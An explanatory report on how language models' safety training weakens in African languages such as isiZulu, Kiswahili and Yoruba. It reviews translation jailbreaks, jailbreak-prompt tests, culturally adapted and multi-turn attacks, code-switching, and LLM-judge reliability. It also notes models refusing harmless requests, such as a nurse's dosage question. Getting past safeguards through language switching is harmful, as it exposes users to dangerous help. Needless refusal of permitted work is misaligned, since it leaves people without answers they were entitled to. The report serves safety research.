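# Weaker safety behaviour of frontier language models in African languages

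## How models learn to refuse, and why the language of a request matters

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue any text it is given. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with extra training that teaches them to answer questions, follow instructions, and refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. The training in refusal works well for plainly worded requests in English. Many researchers have found it less reliable in languages with little text online, which include almost every language native to Africa. A model that refuses a request in English may answer the same request in isiZulu, or give a reply unrelated to the question.

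That finding raises the questions of how large the gap is in current models and what it means for African states. The best-known evidence dates from 2023, and OpenAI has long since replaced the models studied. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that translating a request was mostly no longer enough to get a harmful answer, though the models they tested were some way behind the frontier (the most capable systems available) by the time the paper appeared. Citizens of African states use these systems, but companies and governments elsewhere write most of the safety standards.

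### From web text to refusals

In the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in a stretch of text and adjusts its internal numbers when the prediction is wrong. It learns languages at this stage because the training text includes them. Nothing in this stage concerns whether a question should be answered.

A second stage deals with that. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the recipe that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the model trained on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine alternative answers to the same prompt, and a separate "reward model" learned to predict their rankings. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the gap between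 two scores stands for the odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean that people would pick each answer half the time, and a gap of 2 means that they would pick the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it behaved at the start of this step.

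During InstructGPT's training, contractors put helpfulness first even when a request might do harm. But the same method works just as well for teaching a model to refuse, if developers give it examples of harmful requests and reward it for declining them. This is the core of safety training. Developers also use red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave so that the company can fix weak spots before release. A jailbreak is a successful attempt to get help that safety training should prevent. A translation jailbreak does this only by putting the request into another language.

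According to the InstructGPT paper, the training data for this second stage was over 96% English. That figure describes one model from 2022, not today's models, but it shows how heavily this training can favour English. Ouyang and colleagues also found that InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although it had seen very few of them at this stage, so some of what a model learns in English carries over. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) raise the concern that a model acquires its languages in the first stage while the later safety stage leaves most of them out.

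The lesson itself has changed since then. Older safety training was close to binary: help fully, or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, described the replacement that OpenAI built into GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that stays general and leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a short reason and points to something useful instead. Training scores each answer for helpfulness (h) and for safety (s), both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

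reward = h × s

An answer that plainly breaks the rules has a safety score s of 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A curt refusal is perfectly safe but might have a helpfulness score h of only 0.2, so the model scores higher by declining and offering an alternative. Yuan and colleagues found that this training made models safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones. It also makes refusals harder to measure from outside, since a well-behaved model may now reply at length to a risky question.

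Developers can also add a guard model, a separate model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe so that the product can block the unsafe ones. It can check a request before it reaches the chatbot, or an answer before it reaches the user. Meta's Llama Guard is one example. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) cites Meta's own finding that Llama Guard reduced the rate of rule-breaking answers in eight languages that have plenty of available text, with little or no increase in wrongful refusals.

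A model's own refusals and a separate guard model can fail independently. If a chatbot answers a harmful question in isiZulu, the guard model may block the answer, or it may let the answer through because it can't process isiZulu. A tester using a company's app sees how the whole product behaves, including any guard model, whereas a researcher who downloads an open model and runs it alone sees only the model's own refusals.

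Social media gives a rough idea of what happens when a filter can't read a language. Chamisa (2026), writing for the news site Global Voices, describes moderation systems that rely instead on indirect signals such as user reports and visual cues, and so leave harmful posts up and take harmless ones down. A chatbot's guard model has a different job and usually has no user reports to rely on, but it can also let harmful text through or block harmless text.

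### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text to train on. Many researchers measure this by the language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily in the first stage of training. Deng and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%.

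African languages fall far below that line. Marx and Dunaiski give Kiswahili (which most English-language papers call Swahili) a share of 0.0095%, isiZulu 0.0011% and isiXhosa 0.0007%. That is 95, 11 and 7 pages in every million, compared with around 438,000 for English. The table compares these shares with those of three European languages, taken from Kanepajs and colleagues, and gives the number of people who speak each language.

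| Language | Share of Common Crawl | Pages per million | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 1.7963% | 17,963 | 37.8 million in the EU |
| Estonian | 0.1285% | 1,285 | 0.98 million in the EU |
| Kiswahili | 0.0095% | 95 | tens of millions at least |
| Maltese | 0.0044% | 44 | 0.64 million in the EU |
| isiZulu | 0.0011% | 11 | more than ten million |
| isiXhosa | 0.0007% | 7 | several million |

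The African speaker numbers are accurate only to an order of magnitude (counts of Kiswahili vary widely depending on whether they include second-language speakers), and the European and African shares come from different crawls. The contrast is far too large for either limitation to matter. Maltese has four times as many pages as isiZulu but less than a fifteenth of the speakers, so a language can have little text without having few speakers.

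Text in a language seems to come from institutions. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) sorted the languages in Common Crawl by number of speakers and by institutional support, and found that 100 of the 160 were large languages with such support. Large languages without it barely appeared. The EU publishes its laws and major public documents in all 24 of its official languages, which probably adds a lot of text in Maltese. But official status alone isn't enough, since isiZulu and isiXhosa are official languages of South Africa and still have little text.

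The shares are less precise than their four decimal places suggest. Common Crawl (2024) explains that they count HTML pages by main language, as judged by software that can recognise 160 languages, while Africa has more than 2,000. A page that mixes English and isiZulu counts once, under whichever language the software lists first, and many Africans mix languages (code-switch) in their everyday writing. Language identification is still imperfect, so Common Crawl helped to build a new test for it, *CommonLID* (2026), which covers 109 languages. The shares also don't describe any particular model's training data, because developers filter the archive and add text from elsewhere.

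The quality of the text is a problem as well as the quantity. According to *Lost in Translation* (2023), web text in languages with less data is more often pornographic, nonsensical or not really language, and the clean part tends to come from a few sources such as Wikipedia, the Bible and parliamentary records. A model that has learned a language mostly from scripture and parliamentary debates may have seen little of how its speakers talk about drugs, fraud or self-harm.

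Finally, papers differ on which languages they call low-resource. Deng and colleagues include Bengali, which has some 285 million native speakers, while *Lost in Translation* counts both Bengali and Afrikaans as medium-resource. Afrikaans has the same Common Crawl share as Kiswahili in Marx and Dunaiski's figures. So when two papers disagree about "low-resource languages", they may be referring to different languages.

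### Three things "less safe" can mean

People who call a model less safe in an African language may mean that it gives harmful help it would refuse to give in English. This is the failure that most studies look for and that worries people far beyond Africa, because anyone with a translation tool can try to exploit it.

Weaker safety behaviour can also mean that a model refuses harmless requests. A nurse who asks about a safe dose may get a lecture instead of an answer, and no safety score will show this failure. Models that help with harmful requests more often in a given language do not necessarily refuse harmless ones more often too. Kanepajs and colleagues gave five models 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each of the EU's 24 official languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 helped with harmful requests more often in languages with a smaller share of Common Crawl, but the other three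 models showed no clear relationship. Refusals of harmless requests had no clear relationship with that share in any of the five models.

The model may instead misunderstand the request. This is the usual cause of a deflection, a response that neither helps nor refuses. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) report that GPT-4 repeated phrases, mistook a computer script for a theatre script, and translated the request into English instead of responding to it. Deflections do no direct harm, but they aren't safety, because the model has not recognised anything as harmful. It may fail in the same way when someone asks for help in an emergency.

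### How a safety test works

A test needs a set of requests, a model to answer them, and a grader. Yong and colleagues machine-translated 520 harmful requests from a public English collection, while Deng and colleagues paid native speakers to translate 315. The grader labels each answer, typically as harmful, safe, or nonsensical or irrelevant. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

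The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers and is much cheaper. Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human graders and found high agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). However, the people and GPT-4 both read answers that Google Translate had already translated into English, so the figure does not measure what was lost in translation.

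Suppose a tester gives a chatbot ten harmful requests, first in English and then in isiZulu, with these invented results. In English, the chatbot refuses nine and helps with one. In isiZulu, it refuses four, helps with three and deflects three because it doesn't understand them. The attack success rate is 10% in English and 30% in isiZulu, but the refusal rate changes more, falling from 90% to 40%. If the tester counts only the seven isiZulu requests that the chatbot understood, the attack success rate is 43%. A new version that reads isiZulu better might understand the three requests it used to deflect. If it refuses all three, the attack success rate across all ten requests stays at 30%. If it helps with all three, the rate doubles to 60%, so better comprehension would have made the model more dangerous in isiZulu.

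A model can have a lower attack success rate in one language than in another even though it refuses fewer requests in that language. Yong and colleagues recorded an attack success rate of about 43% for GPT-4 in Scots Gaelic and 29% in Hmong, a language of Southeast Asia and southern China. But GPT-4 refused 45% of the requests in Scots Gaelic and under 5% in Hmong, where two thirds of its answers were unclear.

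Ten requests are also far too few. Three harmful answers out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from roughly 7% to 65%. Published tests are larger, though some are still small. After Marx and Dunaiski discarded weak machine translations, 47 single requests remained, so each one moves the result by about two percentage points.

Translation errors can distort the results of a safety test. Kanepajs and colleagues report that a Latvian speaker checked 19 harmful requests that GPT-4o had accepted in Latvian and found that two had become harmless when translated from English. In one, a phrase about exploiting people had become a phrase about the strengths they bring. GPT-4o gave an appropriate answer, but the test counted it as a successful attack.

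## Tests that translate harmful requests into African languages

The simplest way to look for a gap is to translate harmful English requests and compare the answers. By October 2023 two research groups had done this with isiZulu and Kiswahili. The rates at which chatbots answered the plain translations differed enormously between the two languages. These rates were lower than two of the groups' most striking figures, 79% and 83%. The 79% counts four languages together, and the 83% comes from a test that added a jailbreak prompt (text meant to get the model to ignore its rules) to every request.

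### The isiZulu result from 2023

Yong and colleagues translated their 520 requests into 12 languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4. They used Google Translate to translate the answers back into English, and people labelled each answer as engaging with the request, refusing it, or unclear.

GPT-4's safety training largely failed in isiZulu, whether or not unclear answers are counted. It engaged with 53.08% of the requests in isiZulu (276 of 520), compared with 0.96% in English (5 of 520). In isiZulu it refused 17.12% and gave unclear answers to the remaining 29.80%. If we leave out the unclear answers, on the assumption that GPT-4 mostly hadn't understood those requests, it engaged with about three quarters of the rest.

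For comparison, Yong and colleagues tried the most popular jailbreak prompt on a public sharing site, in English, and got harmful answers 55.77% of the time. So plain translation into isiZulu got harmful answers about as often as a prompt written specifically to defeat the safety training. The English prompt produced more detailed answers than the translated requests did, possibly because GPT-4 wrote better in English.

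The 79.04% figure answers a different question. It assumes an attacker who tries each request in isiZulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani (an indigenous South American language), and it counts a success if GPT-4 engages in any of the four. A request that GPT-4 refused in isiZulu but answered in Scots Gaelic therefore counts. The attacker gets four tries at each request, compared with one in English, and this alone pushes the number up. If success in one language had no bearing on success in another, the four separate rates would combine to

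1 − (1 − 0.531) × (1 − 0.431) × (1 − 0.289) × (1 − 0.160) ≈ 0.84

or 84%, even though the highest rate for a single language is 53%. The real overlap between languages brought the figure down to 79%. That is a reasonable estimate of the risk from someone determined enough to try several languages, but it isn't a rate for isiZulu or for any other language. The fair comparison is with other groups of four, and here the contrast is still stark: the combined rate was 10.96% for Chinese, Arabic, Italian and Hindi.

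It is less clear how much harm the answers could have done. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result and found that GPT-4's answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. The isiZulu answers were not necessarily as empty, but an answer can engage with a harmful request without helping the person who made it. The 53% is best read as the share of requests that GPT-4 went along with, and it may have given real help with far fewer.

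Yong and colleagues called their work preliminary. They tested only one model version in African languages and did not check whether the unclear answers came from bad translations or from GPT-4's limited ability in the language. They suggested that later studies use human translations or requests from speakers of these languages.

### Kiswahili, with and without a jailbreak prompt

Deng and colleagues did use human translations. Their collection, MultiJail, consists of 300 requests from an Anthropic red-teaming dataset and 15 from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. The translations cover nine languages, of which Kiswahili is the only one from sub-Saharan Africa. A second group of native speakers checked a sample of the translations.

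The researchers ran two tests, which they called "unintentional" and "intentional". In the unintentional test they sent the translated request by itself, as an ordinary user might. In the intentional test they added a jailbreak prompt. These are the shares of requests that got a harmful answer:

| Model and language | Request alone | With a jailbreak prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 0.63% | 72.06% |
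| GPT-3.5, Kiswahili | 7.94% | 83.49% |
| GPT-4, English | 0.95% | 28.25% |
| GPT-4, Kiswahili | 6.35% | 43.49% |

With the request alone, GPT-3.5 gave 25 harmful answers in Kiswahili and 2 in English, while GPT-4 gave 20 and 3. Requests in Kiswahili were several times more likely to get a harmful answer, but both models still handled more than 90% of them safely. With the jailbreak prompt, harmful answers were common in both languages. GPT-3.5 gave them to 72% of the requests in English, and switching to Kiswahili added 11 percentage points. For GPT-4, it added 15 points. The jailbreak prompt therefore caused most of the harmful answers, and the 83.49% rate is a poor measure of the effect of translation alone.

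Deng and colleagues concluded that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Kiswahili doesn't fit that pattern well. GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers at the same rate in Kiswahili as in Vietnamese, which the study classes as high-resource, and at less than half its rate in Thai. Bengali, at 28.25%, raised the low-resource average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seem to have understood Kiswahili well enough, since under 2% of their answers to plain requests were irrelevant or nonsensical.

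Smaller open models did much worse. SeaLLM-v2, a model trained for Southeast Asian languages, gave harmful answers to 1.27% of plain requests in English and 30.48% in Kiswahili. Another 64.13% of its Kiswahili answers were irrelevant or nonsensical, and only 5.40% were safe. Vicuna, a model without specific safety training, gave fewer harmful answers in Kiswahili (40.95%) than in English (57.14%). But its share of safe answers also fell, from 37.78% in English to 5.71% in Kiswahili, and more than half of its Kiswahili answers were irrelevant or nonsensical.

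### Why one figure for "African languages" misleads

Both research groups tested the same June 2023 version of GPT-4. One found that it complied with 53% of plain requests in isiZulu, and the other that it gave harmful answers to 6% in Kiswahili. The studies used different requests, translators and graders, which could explain the gap between the two languages. This can be checked because the studies also had six languages in common. The table shows GPT-4's attack success rate for requests without a jailbreak prompt.

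| Language | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 0.95% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 2.54% |
| Chinese | 2.69% | 3.49% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 3.49% |
| Thai | 10.38% | 5.08% |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 12.70% |
| Kiswahili | not tested | 6.35% |
| isiZulu | 53.08% | not tested |

The largest disagreement in a shared language is about five percentage points, in Thai, while the gap between isiZulu and Kiswahili is 47 points. Differences in method could matter more in isiZulu than in Thai or Bengali, particularly if the machine translations were worse, but they are unlikely to explain most of the gap. GPT-4 probably did behave much more safely in Kiswahili than in isiZulu. Kiswahili's share of Common Crawl is nearly nine times that of isiZulu, which may be part of the reason.

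The studies agree only on plain requests. Both groups also tried the same jailbreak prompt in English on the same version of GPT-4, and it worked 56% of the time in one study and 28% in the other. Results with jailbreak prompts seem to depend much more on which requests the researchers chose and how they graded the answers.

### What had changed by 2026

In a May 2026 paper, Marx and Dunaiski of Stellenbosch University in South Africa used Google Translate to translate the MultiJail requests into Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. They tested seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2 Flash, Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 3 mini. With single translated requests, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili.

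Marx and Dunaiski compared their results with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues had found for GPT-3.5 in Kiswahili, and concluded that better safeguards had made translation a less effective jailbreak. But the 83.49% comes from a test with an added jailbreak prompt, which Marx and Dunaiski did not use in their single requests. The comparable figure is 7.94%, GPT-3.5's rate without that prompt. Compared with that, the Kiswahili results show no clear fall. DeepSeek-V3's rate in 2026 was higher than GPT-3.5's in 2023, and the other six models' rates were under 10%, which could be either an improvement or no change.

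The test was too small to settle the matter, because only 47 requests remained after a quality filter. A model with a true harmful-answer rate of 7.94% would give about four harmful answers on average, but could easily give two or seven by chance. Even a model that gave none could have a true rate of around 7%.

The evidence of improvement is much stronger in isiZulu. In 2023 GPT-4 complied with 53% of plain, machine-translated requests, while in 2026 the worst of seven models, DeepSeek-V3, gave harmful answers to 17.4%. That is about eight answers, so its true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 31%, but even 31% is far below 53%. The two studies used different requests, but the two sets had produced similar rates from GPT-4 in the languages they shared, so the choice of requests probably isn't the main reason for the drop. Simply translating a request into isiZulu seems to have become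 a much weaker jailbreak, at least against these models.

The filter is another reason not to read too much into the exact rates. Marx and Dunaiski translated every request into the target language and back into English, and then used three automatic measures to compare the result with the original. BLEU counts exact overlaps of words and phrases, METEOR also gives credit for synonyms, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. A request stayed in the test only if it beat a threshold on all three measures:

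threshold = average score for that language + one standard deviation

The filter was strict, and about 15% of the requests passed. It kept out badly garbled translations but probably favoured short, plainly worded requests, which may not be typical of what people ask. A good score also depends on the translation back into English, so it doesn't guarantee that a native speaker would find the isiZulu natural or even correct.

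Marx and Dunaiski also tested whether language predicted harmful answers and found no statistically significant effect (p = 0.089). If language made no difference, variation at least as large as theirs would occur by chance about 9% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cut-off. They concluded that language doesn't determine whether an answer is harmful. The data don't support so strong a claim, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. English also had the lowest rate of harmful answers for all seven models, which suggests that language may matter.

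Language did clearly affect the type of answer. When the researchers counted harmful, harmless and unrelated answers separately, the differences between languages were statistically significant (p < 0.001), which they attributed to nonsensical or irrelevant output. *TukaBench* (2026), a jailbreak test for African languages, likewise found that these languages mainly increase deflections.

All seven models are older than the current flagship models, and most are the smaller, cheaper versions in their families, so these results don't show how the newest models behave in isiZulu.

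### Longer conversations and the role of translation

Because a single blunt request is the easiest kind to refuse, Marx and Dunaiski also tested conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several messages. They machine-translated 537 English conversations that had already worked as jailbreaks and kept the 55 that passed the quality filter. In every language, these conversations produced harmful answers far more often than single requests did.

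This time the gap between languages was reversed. English had the highest average rate, followed by Afrikaans and Kiswahili, with isiZulu and isiXhosa well behind. One reason may be that people had picked the conversations because they succeeded in English. The models also gave more unrelated or nonsensical answers in isiZulu and isiXhosa, so the lower rates in those languages are poor evidence of stronger safety training.

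Marx and Dunaiski call translation quality the critical factor in whether a jailbreak succeeds in a low-resource language. One of their two pieces of evidence is a strong correlation (0.87 to 0.92) between translation scores and jailbreak success. But they tested only four translated languages, and a language that Google Translate handles badly is likely to be one that chatbots handle badly too. Afrikaans, which had the best translation scores, is also a close relative of Dutch and a fairly close one of English. The correlation therefore can't separate the effect of bad translation from that of a model's own weak grasp of the language.

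Their other evidence comes from native speakers, who corrected the machine-translated first message and then continued the conversation themselves. The averages were as follows.

| Language | Machine-translated script | Human tester | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% | 88.05% | +15.32 |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | +20.04 |
| Kiswahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | +0.99 |
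| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | +12.65 |
| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | +12.31 |

*In English, the script was the original, with no translation.*

The increases in isiZulu and isiXhosa don't clearly support the claim, because the rate also rose in English, where nothing was translated. It rose by 15.32 points in English, more than in isiZulu or isiXhosa, even though English started from the highest rate and so had the least room to rise. The rates probably rose because a person, unlike a script, can adapt to the model's replies. If adapting adds about 15 points in English, it could account for the whole increase in isiZulu and isiXhosa. Afrikaans was the only language whose rate rose more than English's, and the difference was less than five points.

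The two columns also cover different models. People tested only GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Flash and Grok, whereas the scripted averages appear to include all seven models (the percentages match whole numbers out of 385, or 55 conversations for each of seven models). The human tests left out Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model, as well as GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the most vulnerable, so it is hard to know which way this shifts the comparison.

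Individual testers differed far more than the averages did. In isiZulu, one tester got harmful answers in 29% of conversations and another in 79%. In isiXhosa, the range was 37% to 74%. Only one person tested Kiswahili, so its one-point increase may reflect that person's approach more than the language. The breakdown by model lists only 9 conversations for isiXhosa, 10 for Kiswahili and 11 for isiZulu.

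Translation quality must matter somewhat, since a model can't usefully answer a request that has turned into gibberish. To measure how much, researchers would need to send the same models the same conversations in both machine and professional translations, without adapting any messages along the way. Deng and colleagues did something close to this with single requests. When they replaced native speakers' translations with machine translations, GPT-3.5's average rate of harmful answers across the nine languages rose slightly, from 10.19% to 11.15%. That average could hide a larger effect in any one language, and most of the nine have far more text online than isiZulu.

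## Tests built with African speakers

Professional translators can remove garbled sentences from a safety test, but its requests still describe harms that someone thought of in English. In 2026 several groups wrote or adapted requests with people who speak African languages, and some also had native speakers grade the answers. The models usually refused less often in African languages than in English, but only some of them gave more harmful answers. Some of the weakness also appeared in English when a request was about Nigeria or Uganda instead of an unnamed Western country.

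### What literal translation misses

A literal translation keeps the setting of the original. A request about election fraud that mentions American parties still mentions them in a perfect Hausa translation, whereas someone in Kano would ask about Nigerian parties. The topics differ as well. *TukaBench* asked people in Nigeria to write harmful requests from scratch, and their topics included mobile-money scams, pension scams and mob justice. The American and European collections that most tests translate contain little about these subjects.

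Hostility between groups also differs from country to country. Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote requests about stereotypes and insults among Nigeria's Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Fulani for *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*. A model that has learned to recognise American racial slurs may not recognise a Nigerian ethnic insult, and a translated American test would not reveal this.

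Machine translation produces none of the variety found in people's own writing, and it also makes mistakes. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) collected 2,170 free-text answers about health from Kenyans and found dialect, loan words, code-switching and Sheng, an urban slang that draws on Kiswahili and English. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Njuguna and Feng, 2026), native speakers checked Google Translate's Kiswahili and found that it had translated "mixed-race" word for word and invented a word for "Sikh". Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that borrows heavily from English, is mainly spoken and has no standard spelling, so Anyanwu and colleagues had a native speaker translate their requests into it without a machine draft.

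### Fewer refusals, but not always more harm

*TukaBench* (June 2026) covers Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Kiswahili and Yoruba. It has 986 requests per language, in five sets.

| Set | Requests | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Translated, harmful | 100 | JailbreakBench, a public English collection, with its Western settings |
| Translated, harmless | 100 | JailbreakBench's harmless lookalikes |
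| Adapted | 100 | The same harmful requests, moved to African settings |
| Nigerian-written | 343 | New English requests by people in Nigeria, then translated and localised |
| Code-switched | 343 | The Nigerian-written requests in a mix of English and the African language |

There is no code-switched set in isiXhosa, so that language has 643 requests. In each language, two native speakers corrected machine translations. For the adapted and Nigerian-written sets, they also changed names and places to suit the language, for example replacing a Nigerian city with a Kenyan one in Kiswahili.

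GPT-4.1, the LLM judge, labelled every answer as jailbroken (harmful), refused or deflected. The table shows the results for seven of the 16 models, as percentages of the harmful requests.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Deflected, English | Deflected, African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
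| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 83.2 | 63.4 | 7.3 | 25.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| Grok-4 | 23.1 | 9.0 | 72.1 | 78.7 | 4.8 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 11.4 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 61.1 | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| Average of all 16 | 15.8 | 17.2 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 20.1 |

Refusals fell in African languages for 14 of the 16 models, although they fell by less than one percentage point for Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok-4.3. Harmful answers rose in ten models and fell in six. On average, the refusal rate was about 15 percentage points lower in African languages, and deflections replaced nearly all of the missing refusals. Excluding deflections from the total would change the rate of harmful answers.

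Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the Claude models here, had by far the largest rise in harmful answers, and the rise varied widely between languages. On the translated set, it gave harmful answers to 2% of requests in English, 8% in Amharic, 11% in Kiswahili, 34% in Hausa and Igbo, 47% in Chichewa and 58% in Yoruba. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at or below 7% in all of them. A country whose businesses mostly use the cheaper models would therefore see much weaker safety behaviour than the Opus results suggest.

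Grok-4, by contrast, gave fewer harmful answers and refused more often in African languages than in English. But xAI withdrew the model during the study, so its results cover only the tests finished by then.

The averages give equal weight to the translated, adapted and Nigerian-written sets, so 100 translated requests count as much as 343 Nigerian-written ones. They leave out isiXhosa, the harmless requests and the code-switched set. If every request counted equally, GPT-5.2's harmful rates would be about 7.3% in English and 10.9% in the African languages. Both are higher than in the table, but the gap would still be about 3.5 points.

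### African settings weaken refusals in English too

The three sets let readers compare a change of language with a change of setting. These are the average harmful rates for the nine models with published results in each set, excluding isiXhosa.

| Set | English | Six African languages | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | 5.8% | 15.3% | +9.5 |
| Adapted | 17.0% | 20.5% | +3.5 |
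| Nigerian-written | 22.5% | 20.0% | −2.5 |

The language gap is widest for plain translations and disappears for the Nigerian-written requests, mainly because the rate of harmful answers in English nearly quadruples. *TukaBench* concludes that tests made only by translation underestimate the risk in real use. The figures support this for the overall level of harmful answers, but not for the gap between languages, which is larger in a translated test than in one with African settings.

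The English increase cannot all be attributed to a blind spot about Africa, because the adapted requests contain more detail than the originals and some ask for something slightly different. In one published example, a request for a guide to cheating in online exams became a question about how schools in Uganda cheat in national exams. A model might reasonably treat a question about what others do as less dangerous than a request for instructions.

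Before translating the Nigerian-written set, its creators removed requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused. This selects for requests that are less likely to be refused in English, so the English rate is probably too high compared with the rates in African languages. That alone might explain why the gap reversed.

Even so, the setting clearly matters, and a test that changes both the setting and the language can't separate their effects. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, changed both. He tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful requests in each of four Nigerian languages: Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, which has about two million speakers. The English versions were blunt, while the Nigerian-language versions had the same purpose but used a culturally familiar setting. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English and between 35% and 55% in the other languages.

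With 14 requests, a single answer changes the rate by 7.1 percentage points. The published rates are approximate, so the table gives the nearest possible number of refusals and the range of true rates compatible with it.

| Language | Reported refusal rate | Nearest count | Compatible true rates (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 13 of 14 | 69–99% |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 8 of 14 | 33–79% |
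| Igbo | about 50% | 7 of 14 | 27–73% |
| Hausa | about 40% | 6 of 14 | 21–67% |
| Igala | about 35% | 5 of 14 | 16–61% |

The drop from English is probably real for Igala and Hausa, but much less certain for Yoruba. Faruna also argues that the order of the four languages matches the amount of training text in each. But each language differs from the next by only one answer, so another 14 requests could easily change the order.

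Faruna summarises the loss with a measure called Refusal Centroid Drift (RCD), where R_L is the refusal rate in a given language and R_EN is the rate in English:

RCD = 1 − R_L / R_EN

For Igala this gives 1 − 0.35 / 0.90, or about 0.61, which would mean that 61% of the English refusals had disappeared. The paper instead reports 0.55, the difference between the two rates (0.90 − 0.35), and its other values follow the same pattern. Despite its name, RCD measures only the model's answers, not its internal workings.

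The way Faruna counted refusals may also have exaggerated the gap. His software looked for English phrases such as "I cannot" and treated very short answers as refusals. If Gemini gave a long refusal in Yoruba, or a long, irrelevant answer, the software counted it as compliance. Faruna acknowledges the problem with refusals and says that native speakers should review the requests, which reflect only his own knowledge of the four languages. The study is a useful warning about one model, but it can't show how much of the drop came from language.

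### Mixing languages within a request

The code-switched set contains requests that are only partly in an African language. A language model produced these mixed versions from the 343 requests written by Nigerians, and one bilingual speaker per language rewrote those that sounded unnatural. The researchers then compared the results with those for the same requests entirely in the African language.

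When requests included some English, deflections fell in ten of the 12 models with complete results, presumably because the English words helped the models understand. The harmful rate changed by less than four points for 11 of the 12. GPT-5.2 refused about 75% of requests written entirely in an African language and 83% of those that included some English. It also refused 83% of the fully English versions, so mixing in English seems to have restored its usual refusal rate.

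Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, as its harmful rate rose from 2.7% to 26.8%. Its deflections fell from 60% to 9%, while its refusals rose from 37% to 64%. Most of the deflected requests therefore became refusals, but many became harmful answers. The very low harmful rate in the main results table depended on those deflections, so it is little reassurance for speakers who mix languages.

Such a large swing calls for caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model Qwen 3.5 moved in the opposite direction, with deflections up by more than 20 points under code-switching. It's hard to see why a little English would help one version of Gemini so much and confuse another. The judge also had instructions to label incomplete and evasive answers as deflected, which helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 22% of requests even in English. Some of the change may come from answers that were cut short or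 vague in one run but not the other.

### When native speakers grade the answers

All these rates depend on how well GPT-4.1 can read the answers. To check this, *TukaBench* had native speakers label 1,500 answers from five models, covering the same 50 requests in six languages. Three speakers labelled each answer, and GPT-4.1's label matched the majority label 65% of the time.

| Language | Agreement between GPT-4.1 and native speakers |
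|---|---|
| Kiswahili | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 66.1% |
| Yoruba | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 57.0% |

Newer judges did only slightly better, at 69.5% for Gemini 3.5 and 68.2% for Claude Opus 5. Amharic, which has its own script, was also the hardest language for people. The three annotators chose three different labels for 36 of the 250 Amharic answers, and the researchers left those answers out.

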